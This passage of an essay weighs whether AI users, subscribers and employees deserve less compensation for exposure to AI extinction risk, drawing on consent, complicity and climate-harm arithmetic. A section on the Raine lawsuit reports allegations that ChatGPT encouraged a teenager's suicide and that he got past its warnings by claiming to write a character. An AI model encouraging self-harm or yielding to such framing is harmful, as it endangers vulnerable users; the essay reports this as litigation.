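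The case for leaving users' claims alone therefore requires only the premise that people are not responsible for dangers they didn't bring on themselves, which is much weaker than a premise about reasonable avoidability. Reasonable avoidability matters more for someone like the chief scientist, who could have removed a tenth of the risk but might have had to give up a career to do it.

Losing a complaint need not remove a person's other claims. Stemplowska points out that, for Scanlon, Curious may have no complaint about falling ill and still be entitled to medical care. Similarly, a participant who had no complaint about the risk could still be owed a share of AI's gains on other grounds, such as need.

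### Vetoes and majorities

If users never had a real choice, developers could try to offer one, but they would face the veto problem that Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In medicine, informed consent gives a single patient or research participant a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. This works because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it. Nobody can refuse the risk from AI in that way. Yet Hansson thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

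It is hard to treat using AI as consent to its risks. If subscribing counted as consent, then not subscribing should count as refusal, and billions of people have refused in this sense without any effect on the risk. It would be unfair to hold subscribers to their consent when refusing would have left them facing the same risk.

Some philosophers would allow risky projects without everyone's agreement, but only under certain conditions. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers a proposal even closer to the Risk Compensation Principle, in which people may sometimes infringe the right but must always pay compensation when they do. The paper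 concludes that this faces serious practical problems. That seems plausible, since every car journey could create a debt to every pedestrian.

Both proposals give people something in place of the veto they lack. Participants lack a veto as much as everyone else, so they should be included. Hansson's condition does leave some room to give participants less, because a user who already gains a lot from AI may have received part of what a fair system owes her. But that reduction would be based on the benefits she has received, and it would apply even if she had never accepted the risk.

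In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström wants collective consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. This could make it legitimate for developers to proceed, but it would not show that the minority had agreed to the risk. People who said no and were overruled would seem to have an especially good claim to compensation.

### People who want the gamble

Some people would accept a substantial risk of extinction if asked. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development for a risk below 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his Faust parameter.

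Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much more detailed case for taking the gamble. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and everyone now alive is on course to join them. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

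(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and he adjusts his later models for this caution. These models still favour launching within a few years under a wide range of assumptions.

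An 80-year-old woman with heart disease who has thought about the risk from AI and would have accepted it may still have a complaint if nobody asked her. She resembles a patient whose surgeon operates while she is asleep, when he could easily have waited for her to wake up. That patient can object even if she would have agreed and the operation goes well. Even if Arneson can't complain about the missing umbrella, his picnic is a worse comparison, because nobody causes the rain, while developers create the risk from AI. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which is a surprising omission from an argument that relies on a comparison with surgery.

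If the woman thinks the gamble the developers gave her is a good one, she can no longer complain that it is bad. She also loses most of the case for being paid $100,000, since that sum was meant to compensate her for a burden. Her claim would fail for much the same reason as the claim of Simons's passenger who urged the driver to speed. She can still complain that the developers didn't ask her, but it is hard to say how much money that complaint is worth.

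She might also be willing to gamble, but not at this level of risk. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, his formula recommends waiting a little over three years, until it is about 10%. A developer who launched immediately would expose her to twice the risk she had reason to accept. Häggström similarly points out, in discussing the Faust parameter, that accepting a 2% risk once is very different from accepting it for every new model. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

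Whether the gamble is good also depends on who gets the medicine. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that people in general would live longer, and he leaves aside the possibility that the leading country's citizens would benefit more than others. The surgery analogy works for the girl in Azerbaijan only if the cure reaches her village. In that respect, his argument supports his earlier proposal, made with colleagues, that she should share in the gains.

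A person's reasons for accepting the risk have little to do with whether they use AI. Bostrom thinks that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Suppose again that it would add 20 years to each person's life. By the same calculation, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, and someone with 60 years left only up to 25%. A nursing-home resident who has never opened a chatbot would therefore have more reason to accept the risk than a healthy young programmer who uses one all day. If willingness weakens a claim, a fund would have to find out who was willing, and a list of subscribers would be little help.

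The fund couldn't work this out from people's ages and health, either. Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a slower approach for the sake of a grandchild, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. The fund could ask each claimant directly, but very few would say yes once they learned that it would cost them $100,000.

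## When helping to create a risk weakens a claim

Complicity and consent are separate grounds for weakening a person's claim, and neither implies the other. An engineer who trains frontier models may be appalled by the danger and not accept it, while a man in a nursing home may gladly accept the gamble though he did nothing to create it. Complicity also avoids the main problem with consent, which is that a participant cannot escape the risk by staying out. Even so, she can help to impose it on other people.

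### Who is complicit

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues, against a common assumption, that people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about his book on the subject, reports that a thousand planes with 8,000 crewmen probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night, and that 999 planes would have killed just as many. Each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference, but Kutz holds them all accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

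This account fits the employees of an AI company quite well, because they knowingly work on a shared project, but it doesn't fit the company's customers. Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, argues that individual polluters, unlike the bombers, are not intentional participants in a collective act, so the usual basis for complicity is missing. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with her tax return is more like a polluter than a bomber. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, which might make a subscriber complicit if she had taken the warnings about extinction seriously.

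*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) bases complicity on contribution rather than participation. A person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to someone else's wrong, and she knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that it does. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) classes them as co-principals, each fully responsible for the outcome. Executives who decide to train a dangerous model would be co-principals.

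Complicity comes in degrees, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no responsibility for it, and therefore no blame. There are no units for measuring contribution, responsibility or blame, but a fund could still use them as a list of questions to ask about a claim.

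| Factor | Questions for the fund |
|---|---|
| Badness | Is the developer wrongly endangering people, and how gravely? |
| Responsibility | Did the participant act freely? Did she know about the danger and her own part in it, or should she have known? |
| Contribution | How likely is it that the catastrophe would need her help? How close was she to the decision to train or release the model? Can she still undo what she did? |
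| Shared purpose | Did she help to make the plan, adopt it eagerly or merely go along with it? |

Lepora and Goodin suggest judging how much a contribution matters by its centrality. This is the proportion of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If there are four equally likely ways an AI catastrophe could come about, and an engineer's work on long-term memory is necessary for one of them, the centrality of that work is a quarter. One user's subscription would be necessary for almost none of them, so its centrality would be close to zero.

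The Risk Compensation Principle allows a fund to pay people without deciding whether developers are doing wrong. A fund that reduced payments for complicity would have to decide this, because if developers may permissibly impose a 1% risk of extinction, nobody is complicit in imposing it, however much they helped.

### What one subscription adds to the risk

*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, an older forum post, describes its author's subscription, which cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion. That figure projects recent revenue over twelve months and is not a year's actual sales, but it is adequate for illustration. On these figures, the subscriber supplies about five billionths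 of OpenAI's revenue.

Now assign a 1% risk of extinction wholly to that revenue. Among 8.3 billion people, a 1% risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, and the subscriber's share is

($240 ÷ $50 billion) × 1% × 8.3 billion ≈ 0.4 expected deaths

At $10 million a life, she has done $4 million of expected damage with one year's subscription.

Suppose instead that the race to build advanced AI would go on unchanged without her money. Investors would replace it, or a rival would build the same model in the same month. The risk is 1% whether or not she subscribes, and her share in creating it is close to zero.

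The arithmetic is right in both calculations. The larger figure comes from dividing the total among everyone who paid, while the smaller one measures what would change if she stopped paying. Philosophers have argued for years about which to use for greenhouse gases.

John Nolt used the averaging method to estimate how much harm an average American does. Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring* that Nolt took an American born in 1960, whose lifetime emissions come to about one two-billionth of the gases that people will have added to the atmosphere by 2040. If climate change kills or severely harms two billion people over the next thousand years, the American is responsible for one of them. Eriksson reports in *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* that a discussion group raised the obvious objection that some Americans emit far more than others. Similarly,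 a business that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI models contributes far more to AI risk than someone who pays $20 a month.

Kawall objects that Nolt treats a diluted poison like a concentrated one. Giving one person a lethal dose is murder, but dividing the dose among two billion people may harm nobody. This is a good objection to Nolt, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because the subscriber isn't giving each person a tiny, harmless dose. On the averaging method, she gives each person about a one-in-20-billion chance of the full dose, and everyone would receive it together.

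Other critics deny that one person's emissions do any harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend a pleasure drive in a gas-guzzling car by comparing climate harm to the sliminess of oil, which no single molecule has. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), a blog post, replies that if a large enough quantity does harm and a small enough one doesn't, some addition must have made the difference. Nobody knows which addition that will be, so each one accounts for a share of the expected harm.

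The same reasoning applies to subscriptions. Suppose that OpenAI would cancel a data centre only if it lost a million customers. Only the millionth departure would make a difference. A customer who has no idea how many others have left has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the millionth, so the expected effect of her leaving is a millionth of a data centre. A contribution is therefore not negligible just because it is small.

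The averaging figure falls to zero only if the money lost from many cancellations together would make no difference to the risk. If investors and rivals would replace whatever OpenAI lost, then 50 million cancellations would achieve as little as one. The estimates of 0.4 and zero deaths rest on opposite assumptions about replacement, and the true figure could easily lie between them. If a tenth of the risk would disappear along with the revenue, her share is 0.04 deaths, or $400,000.

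*Cancelling GPT subscription*, another forum post, argues that investors would lose interest if nobody paid for AI models. Forlini's reporting supports this, since OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, possibly in part because its revenue growth has slowed. But a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover many cancellations. Some of its customers are also moving to competitors instead of giving up AI. The company expects to burn through $45 billion this year, and if the risk comes from everything it spends and not only from what customers pay, the subscriber's share falls by about half even on the averaging method.

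The climate debate raises another problem, which is how to treat small expected harms. In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) argues that each person's emissions certainly do expected harm, because a Sunday drive changes the weather decades later and makes the expected outcome slightly worse. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, replies that breathing also emits carbon dioxide, so Broome's argument implies that taking an avoidable breath is wrong. A fund that counted every expected harm from AI would similarly have to count posting a recipe online, since companies train models on public web pages. It would need a minimum below which contributions didn't count.

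Even a careful estimate may be very imprecise. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, calculates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and that the same emissions shorten them by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

### "Someone else would have done it"

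The argument that others would do the same thing anyway matters beyond subscriptions, because nearly everyone who works on AI can make it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who needs legal help and can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes such systems are gradually disempowering humanity, and he cares about that. But his own choice adds little to the problem, and if he expects others to use the systems anyway, he has even less reason to pay the extra $9,900.

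*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes Elon Musk's reasoning for founding an AI company. He said that AI development was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. The page expresses doubt that this reasoning is the main motive at most AI labs, and puts more weight on optimism and on people growing used to extreme risks.

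The reasoning that someone else would do the work anyway has some force as a guide to what to do next. The philosopher Mark Budolfson defends the idea that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. But the reasoning is a much weaker answer to a charge of complicity. If it excused everyone who was replaceable, it would excuse all the airmen who bombed Dresden, and thousands of people could work on creating a 1% risk of extinction without any of them counting as having contributed to it.

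Lepora and Goodin's idea of centrality offers a compromise. An engineer was not necessary on any route to the risk if her employer would certainly have hired someone just as good. If there was a 30% chance that the post would have stayed empty long enough to matter, the fund should count 30% of the difference she made. The engineer would have to give reasons to think a replacement was ready, and "someone else would have done it" is a weak reason when companies pay millions of dollars for particular people.

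### Why contributing might reduce a person's own claim

So far, complicity only gives participants duties to other people. A Dresden airman may owe the city's survivors an apology, or something more. But if a German bomb had destroyed his own house, his part in the raid would be no reason for a British fund for bombed houses to pay him less. Reducing a participant's payment from an AI risk fund therefore needs a further argument, and three are plausible.

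**Comparative fault** reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to her share of the fault for her own injury. The subscriber supplied five billionths of the money behind the danger to herself, so even if subscribing was unreasonable, a $100,000 claim falls by only a twentieth of a cent. The chief scientist could remove a tenth of the risk by resigning. If staying was wrong, that tenth is self-inflicted, and a claim of the same size falls by $10,000.

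**The rule against profiting from one's own wrong** is best known from *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a man poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit. Ronald Dworkin, who made the case famous among philosophers, observed that the law does not always follow this principle. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can gain a right to cross it.

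Compensation for a risk is not obviously a profit, since it is meant to make up for a burden. Most participants would be owed the same sum if they had stayed out, so their participation is not the reason they are owed it. If the poisoner had not killed his grandfather, he would have had to wait for his inheritance and might have lost it, as his grandfather was thinking of changing the will. The rule against profiting from one's own wrong does apply where the wrong increases the person's own payment. By staying, the chief scientist raises everyone's claim from $90,000 to $100,000, including the scientist's own. Refusing to pay the extra $10,000 produces the same reduction as comparative fault, and only one of the two should be applied to that sum. An employee's salary and shares look much more like profits than the compensation does, but taking those would tax participation rather than reduce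 the claim.

**Mutual imposition** is the most promising argument for a fund, because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that people have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are greater than the risks those people impose in return and different in kind. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so neither pilot can recover from the other without proving negligence. A homeowner under the flight path endangers neither pilot and can recover even if both flew perfectly, and Jeb is in the same position on his farm.

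In one of Fletcher's central cases, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to it. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably, since putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage. Similarly, an AI developer who could prove that going ahead was reasonable might still owe compensation.

Fletcher also thinks that a careless victim loses a claim because the carelessness makes the risks reciprocal again. This gives a test for participants, which is to compare the danger they impose with the danger they face:

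- The developer exposes the subscriber to a one-in-100 chance of death. Even on the averaging method, she exposes the developer's staff to about one in 20 billion. The risks are nowhere near reciprocal, and she keeps her claim against the developer.
- Two subscribers who pay the same amount endanger each other equally. Their claims against each other cancel.
- The heads of two rival AI companies may impose similar risks on each other, so neither has much of a claim against the other.
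- The girl in Azerbaijan endangers nobody. She has a claim against all of them, including the subscriber.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the subscriber owes the girl a twentieth of a cent. But she also owes that much to nearly everyone else who does not take part, and if she owed it to all 8.3 billion people, the total would be the same $4 million as before. If a fund subtracted that total from her $100,000, she would receive nothing and owe the fund the difference.

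Collecting the $4 million from the subscriber would be a mistake, because the calculation assigns the whole risk to revenue and leaves no share for the executives who chose to take it, the engineers who trained the model or the investors who paid for the chips. If the fund also charged the developer for the full risk, it would collect twice for the same risk. The $4 million is better treated as an upper limit on what the subscriber could owe, and it assumes that nobody would replace her money.

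Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for reciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. These considerations also favour the girl over the subscriber, who could have cancelled and who gets something for her money. They favour the subscriber over the developer, who could have avoided far more of the risk and stands to gain far more.

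### Whom experts hold responsible

Contribution thus matters most for the few people who can change the risk noticeably, and a survey of experts is consistent with this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 participants rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 AI risks, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and false information, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

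Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same ratings on most. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 on most risks. The results for users are less clear, because Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high across many risks in another. The experts also thought users and the public were the most vulnerable groups. One expert objected to giving the public any responsibility, arguing that they lack "the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

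A fund should be careful with these ratings. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they asked for a single rating, so the study does not show separately who can reduce the risks. They do argue that for the most severe harms, anything users did would come too late or be on too small a scale. The ratings also concern who should deal with a danger, which is different from who is to blame for it. The study has no separate category for investors, voters or a developer's individual employees, so a high rating for a company is little evidence of how responsible any one employee is.

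### Contributors who may lower the risk

Some people work for AI companies because they expect to make the danger smaller. If a safety researcher cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, she saves 830,000 lives in expectation. None of the three arguments gives a fund a reason to pay her less, because she has not added to her own exposure, increased her own claim or imposed a risk on anyone else.

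The researcher might still be complicit. On Kutz's account, she takes part in the company's project whatever she hopes to achieve there. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies that supply a warlord because people will otherwise starve, and think it more honest to call this a lesser evil than to deny that it is an evil. Perhaps the researcher owes the public a similar explanation, but it is hard to see why she would owe them part of her compensation.

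It is hard to know whether a safety researcher at an AI company lowered the risk. Safety work also makes models easier to sell, and a company that trusts its safeguards may release a more dangerous model sooner. Her own opinion is poor evidence, since she has a salary and a self-image to protect. If another capable person would have taken her job, she must discount the good she did there by as much as any harm.

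Companies make a similar argument when they say that withdrawing would leave the race to more reckless rivals. The blog post on Kutz describes a comparable problem on the Washington Beltway, where nearly everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies each day. A single driver who slowed down would make the road slightly more dangerous. Every driver can truthfully say this, so a fund that accepted it as a complete defence would hold no driver responsible for the deaths.

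## Judging the claims of users

Among ordinary users, the weakest claim would belong to a well-informed adult who pays for AI, enjoys it and could easily do without it. Suppose a man pays $20 a month for a chatbot, mostly to plan holidays and settle arguments. He has read the experts' warnings, puts the risk of extinction at 1%, as the fund does, and would hardly miss the chatbot if he cancelled. If the fund can't justify paying him less, it will struggle to justify paying other customers less.

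### What users know about the risk

Stein and Chamberlain both doubt that most users understand the dangers of AI well enough to have accepted them. But many Americans say they are worried about AI. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

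People can worry about their jobs or privacy without thinking about extinction, but some pollsters have asked about extinction directly, as in YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026), The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports another survey, which YouGov ran for Yahoo News.

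| Survey | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 US citizens | 43% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% think AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | 45% concerned that AI will end the human race, 18% not sure |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think it likely that AI will cause human extinction |
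| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026 | US adults | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

Answers about concern are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, and a fatalist who puts it at 20% may not be concerned at all. The two surveys that asked about likelihood, eight months apart, got results of 53% and 27%. They used different wording and sampled different groups, but a gap that large would be surprising if many people held a settled view of the risk.

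Poll answers also may not show how seriously people take the danger. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Saying that extinction is likely is therefore weak evidence that someone took the danger seriously when they signed up for a chatbot. These voters may still have been sincere, since a person who can't pay the rent may reasonably put prices first.

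The available comparisons between users and non-users are about AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 29% of heavy users expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of non-users. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a similar gap in a Gallup survey, where 71% of people who used generative AI every day and 35% of people who never used it called it just another advance that humans will learn to use.

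These figures complicate the case for reducing users' claims. Heavy users are the most likely to have heard the warnings, but they also seem more likely to dismiss them, and someone who has dismissed a risk hasn't accepted it. They may also overestimate what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of those who used AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works. Daily users got 49% right when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, about what they would have scored by guessing.

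General worry therefore doesn't amount to knowing the risk. The enthusiast does know it, but a fund couldn't identify him by how often he uses AI or how anxious he is. His knowledge also counts only from the time he acquired it. SmarterArticles describes the news in autumn 2026 that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. If the enthusiast first took the danger seriously then, his subscription payments from 2024 are not evidence that he accepted it.

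### Whether users chose to use AI

Many people use AI because their employer expects it. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI uses it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work have to. The requirement may be spreading. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people who never used AI at their workplace fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025, as employers brought in new tools. Some employees who are required to use AI would gladly use it anyway, but a fund has no practical way to tell them apart from colleagues who would rather not.

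Other people use AI because a company has added it to something they already used. Google shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Office. About a third of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they have a smart speaker. A woman who searches for a bus timetable and gets a paragraph from a language model has used AI without deciding to. It would be absurd to pay her less than a neighbour who read the timetable at the bus stop.

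Children can't accept the risk, however keen they are to use AI. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company in October 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. A fund should ignore anything a person did with AI before turning 18, even if they claim as an adult.

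Many adults get by without AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 21% had not used it in the past month, up from 16% in the spring, and among people over 65 the figure was 34%. Customers can also leave in protest, as the forum post on cancelling GPT subscriptions urges them to do. A boycott shows that many people can choose not to use a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they can avoid the risk from AI.

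So when the enthusiast freely chose his chatbot, he didn't also choose the exposure. His claim would be much weaker if, like Simons's passenger who urges the driver to speed, he wanted developers to take less care. Few users seem to want this. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% said they shouldn't. Since 72% of adults in the Rutgers survey had used a major AI tool, at least four in five users must support the standards, even if everyone who didn't support them was a user. Among Annenberg's heavy users, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 6% thought it had done too much.

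If the enthusiast is among the 9% who gave that answer in the Quinnipiac poll, a fund has a real argument for paying him less. The same argument would apply equally to a non-user who gave that answer.

### What the terms of use cover

A developer could argue that the enthusiast accepted the risk when he accepted the terms of use. But Scanlon's example of the "Agree" button suggests that users can't sign away something so important with a click, and OpenAI's terms don't include a waiver of this kind of claim anyway. They never mention extinction. The closest they come is a sentence about OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

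In the most important clause, the user agrees that "any use of outputs from our service is at your sole risk". An output is whatever the model produces in response to the user. The clause would apply if the chatbot recommended a closed hotel to the enthusiast, and perhaps if it recommended a dangerous hiking trail. It doesn't cover a catastrophe that starts in a developer's data centre during a training run, which would affect him even if he had never used an output.

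A second clause limits OpenAI's total liability "under these terms" to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The enthusiast has paid $240, so if the limit applied, he could recover only $240 of his $100,000 claim. But his claim doesn't arise under the terms, because he would have it even if he had never opened an account. The limit also applies only as far as the law allows, and people in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area agree to a separate version.

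The arbitration clause is broader. It covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" the terms or the services, even one that arose before the terms existed, and it prevents users from joining a class action. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. A court might decide that a claim for exposure to extinction relates to OpenAI's services, because the services help pay for its research. The enthusiast would then have to take his claim to arbitration, where similar claims are heard in batches of up to 50. A million users with the same lawyers would need at least 20,000 batches, while non-users could bring a single class action. The clause could make a user's claim against OpenAI much harder to pursue, but that is no reason to think he is owed less, and a fund needn't copy it.

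Businesses get better terms in one respect. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect customers who connect their own software to its models against some claims that the output infringes intellectual property. This promise and the "sole risk" clause both divide up the ordinary commercial risks of using a model's output. Other developers have their own contracts, so a fund that relied on the terms would also have to pay people differently depending on which chatbot they used.

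### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

OpenAI has already used its terms as a defence to a claim over a death. Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company claimed that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

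OpenAI also blamed Adam's conduct. TechSpot quotes the company as attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to Gizmodo, he allegedly broke rules that required a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also cited the "sole risk" clause, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Adam's parents say he got past the warnings easily, for instance by pretending to work on a character, and their lawyer called the company's response disturbing.

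These arguments are not very consistent. If Adam wasn't allowed to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, it is hard to see how he could have agreed on his own to bear the risk of using it. The reported defences also rely on a contract and on broken rules, neither of which shows that he understood what ChatGPT might do to him.

No court appears to have ruled on these defences yet. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed one of them, which concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

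Even a complete victory for OpenAI would give a fund little guidance on catastrophic risk. The "sole risk" clause is strongest in a case like *Raine*, where the alleged harm came through the chatbot's answers to the person who died. The misuse argument is that he helped to cause his own death. But the enthusiast planning a holiday hasn't broken any rules, and nothing he types exposes him to extinction.

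### What different users contribute

The enthusiast's money helps fund the danger, but comparative fault would reduce his $100,000 claim by only about a twentieth of a cent for that contribution.

Free users contribute to OpenAI without paying it. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* let businesses buy advertising campaigns, and the company may train its models on users' conversations unless they opt out. But one person's chats are a minute part of the training data, and showing that person advertisements probably earns OpenAI well below the $240 a year that a subscriber pays. If a subscriber's contribution is too small to count, a free user's is too.

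Large customers contribute more, but this still has little effect on any person's claim. A business that spends $10,000 a day on OpenAI's models spends $3.65 million a year, about 15,000 times as much as the enthusiast. The owner can claim compensation for her exposure, although the business can't claim for its own. If the fund attributed all of the spending to her and treated it as her fault, her $100,000 claim would fall by about $7. Employees who use the models on her instructions should lose nothing, because otherwise the fund would count the same money twice.

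Firms that build products on the models are harder to judge. OpenAI's business terms allow them to build its models into applications for their own customers. A firm that sells an AI legal assistant to a thousand law offices pays some of their money to OpenAI, and the fund would have to count that money as either the firm's contribution or the law offices', not both. Most such products add no more to the risk than the money does. A founder could add far more by giving a model control of laboratory equipment without proper safeguards. Her contribution would then depend almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe was to require her product, rather than on how much she paid OpenAI.

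There is therefore little reason to pay the enthusiast less. A fund could fairly reduce his payment if he had knowingly agreed to bear the risk without compensation, or if he wanted developers to take less care than they owed him, but his subscription isn't evidence of either.

| User | Possible ground for reduction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Child | None | None |
| Adult who uses AI because of a job or a default setting | Acceptance, but the use wasn't freely chosen | None |
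| Free user by choice | Contribution through advertising and training data | Negligible |
| Ordinary subscriber | Contribution through payments | Negligible |
| Informed, paying enthusiast | Acceptance | Very weak from use alone; strong with an explicit waiver or a real preference for less care |
| Owner of a business that spends heavily on AI | Contribution through payments | Very weak |
| Founder whose product adds a serious danger of its own | Contribution through the product | Possibly strong, depending on the product |

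## Judging the claims of employees

People who work for AI companies usually know more about the danger than users do, contribute far more to it and earn their living from it. Many of them could find another job quickly. Nineteenth-century judges would probably have refused them compensation, because they thought workers accepted the dangers of a job by doing it.

### How courts stopped treating work as consent

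In *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), a switchman's mistake derailed a train and its driver lost a hand. The Massachusetts court held that the driver had accepted the risk that a fellow employee would be careless. Simons notes that nobody had to prove the driver knew of this risk, or even that he should have known. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw presumed that the driver's wages reflected it.

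The same court was even harsher in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900). Lamson complained that the racks where he worked were dangerous, and his employer told him to use them or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court denied him any compensation.

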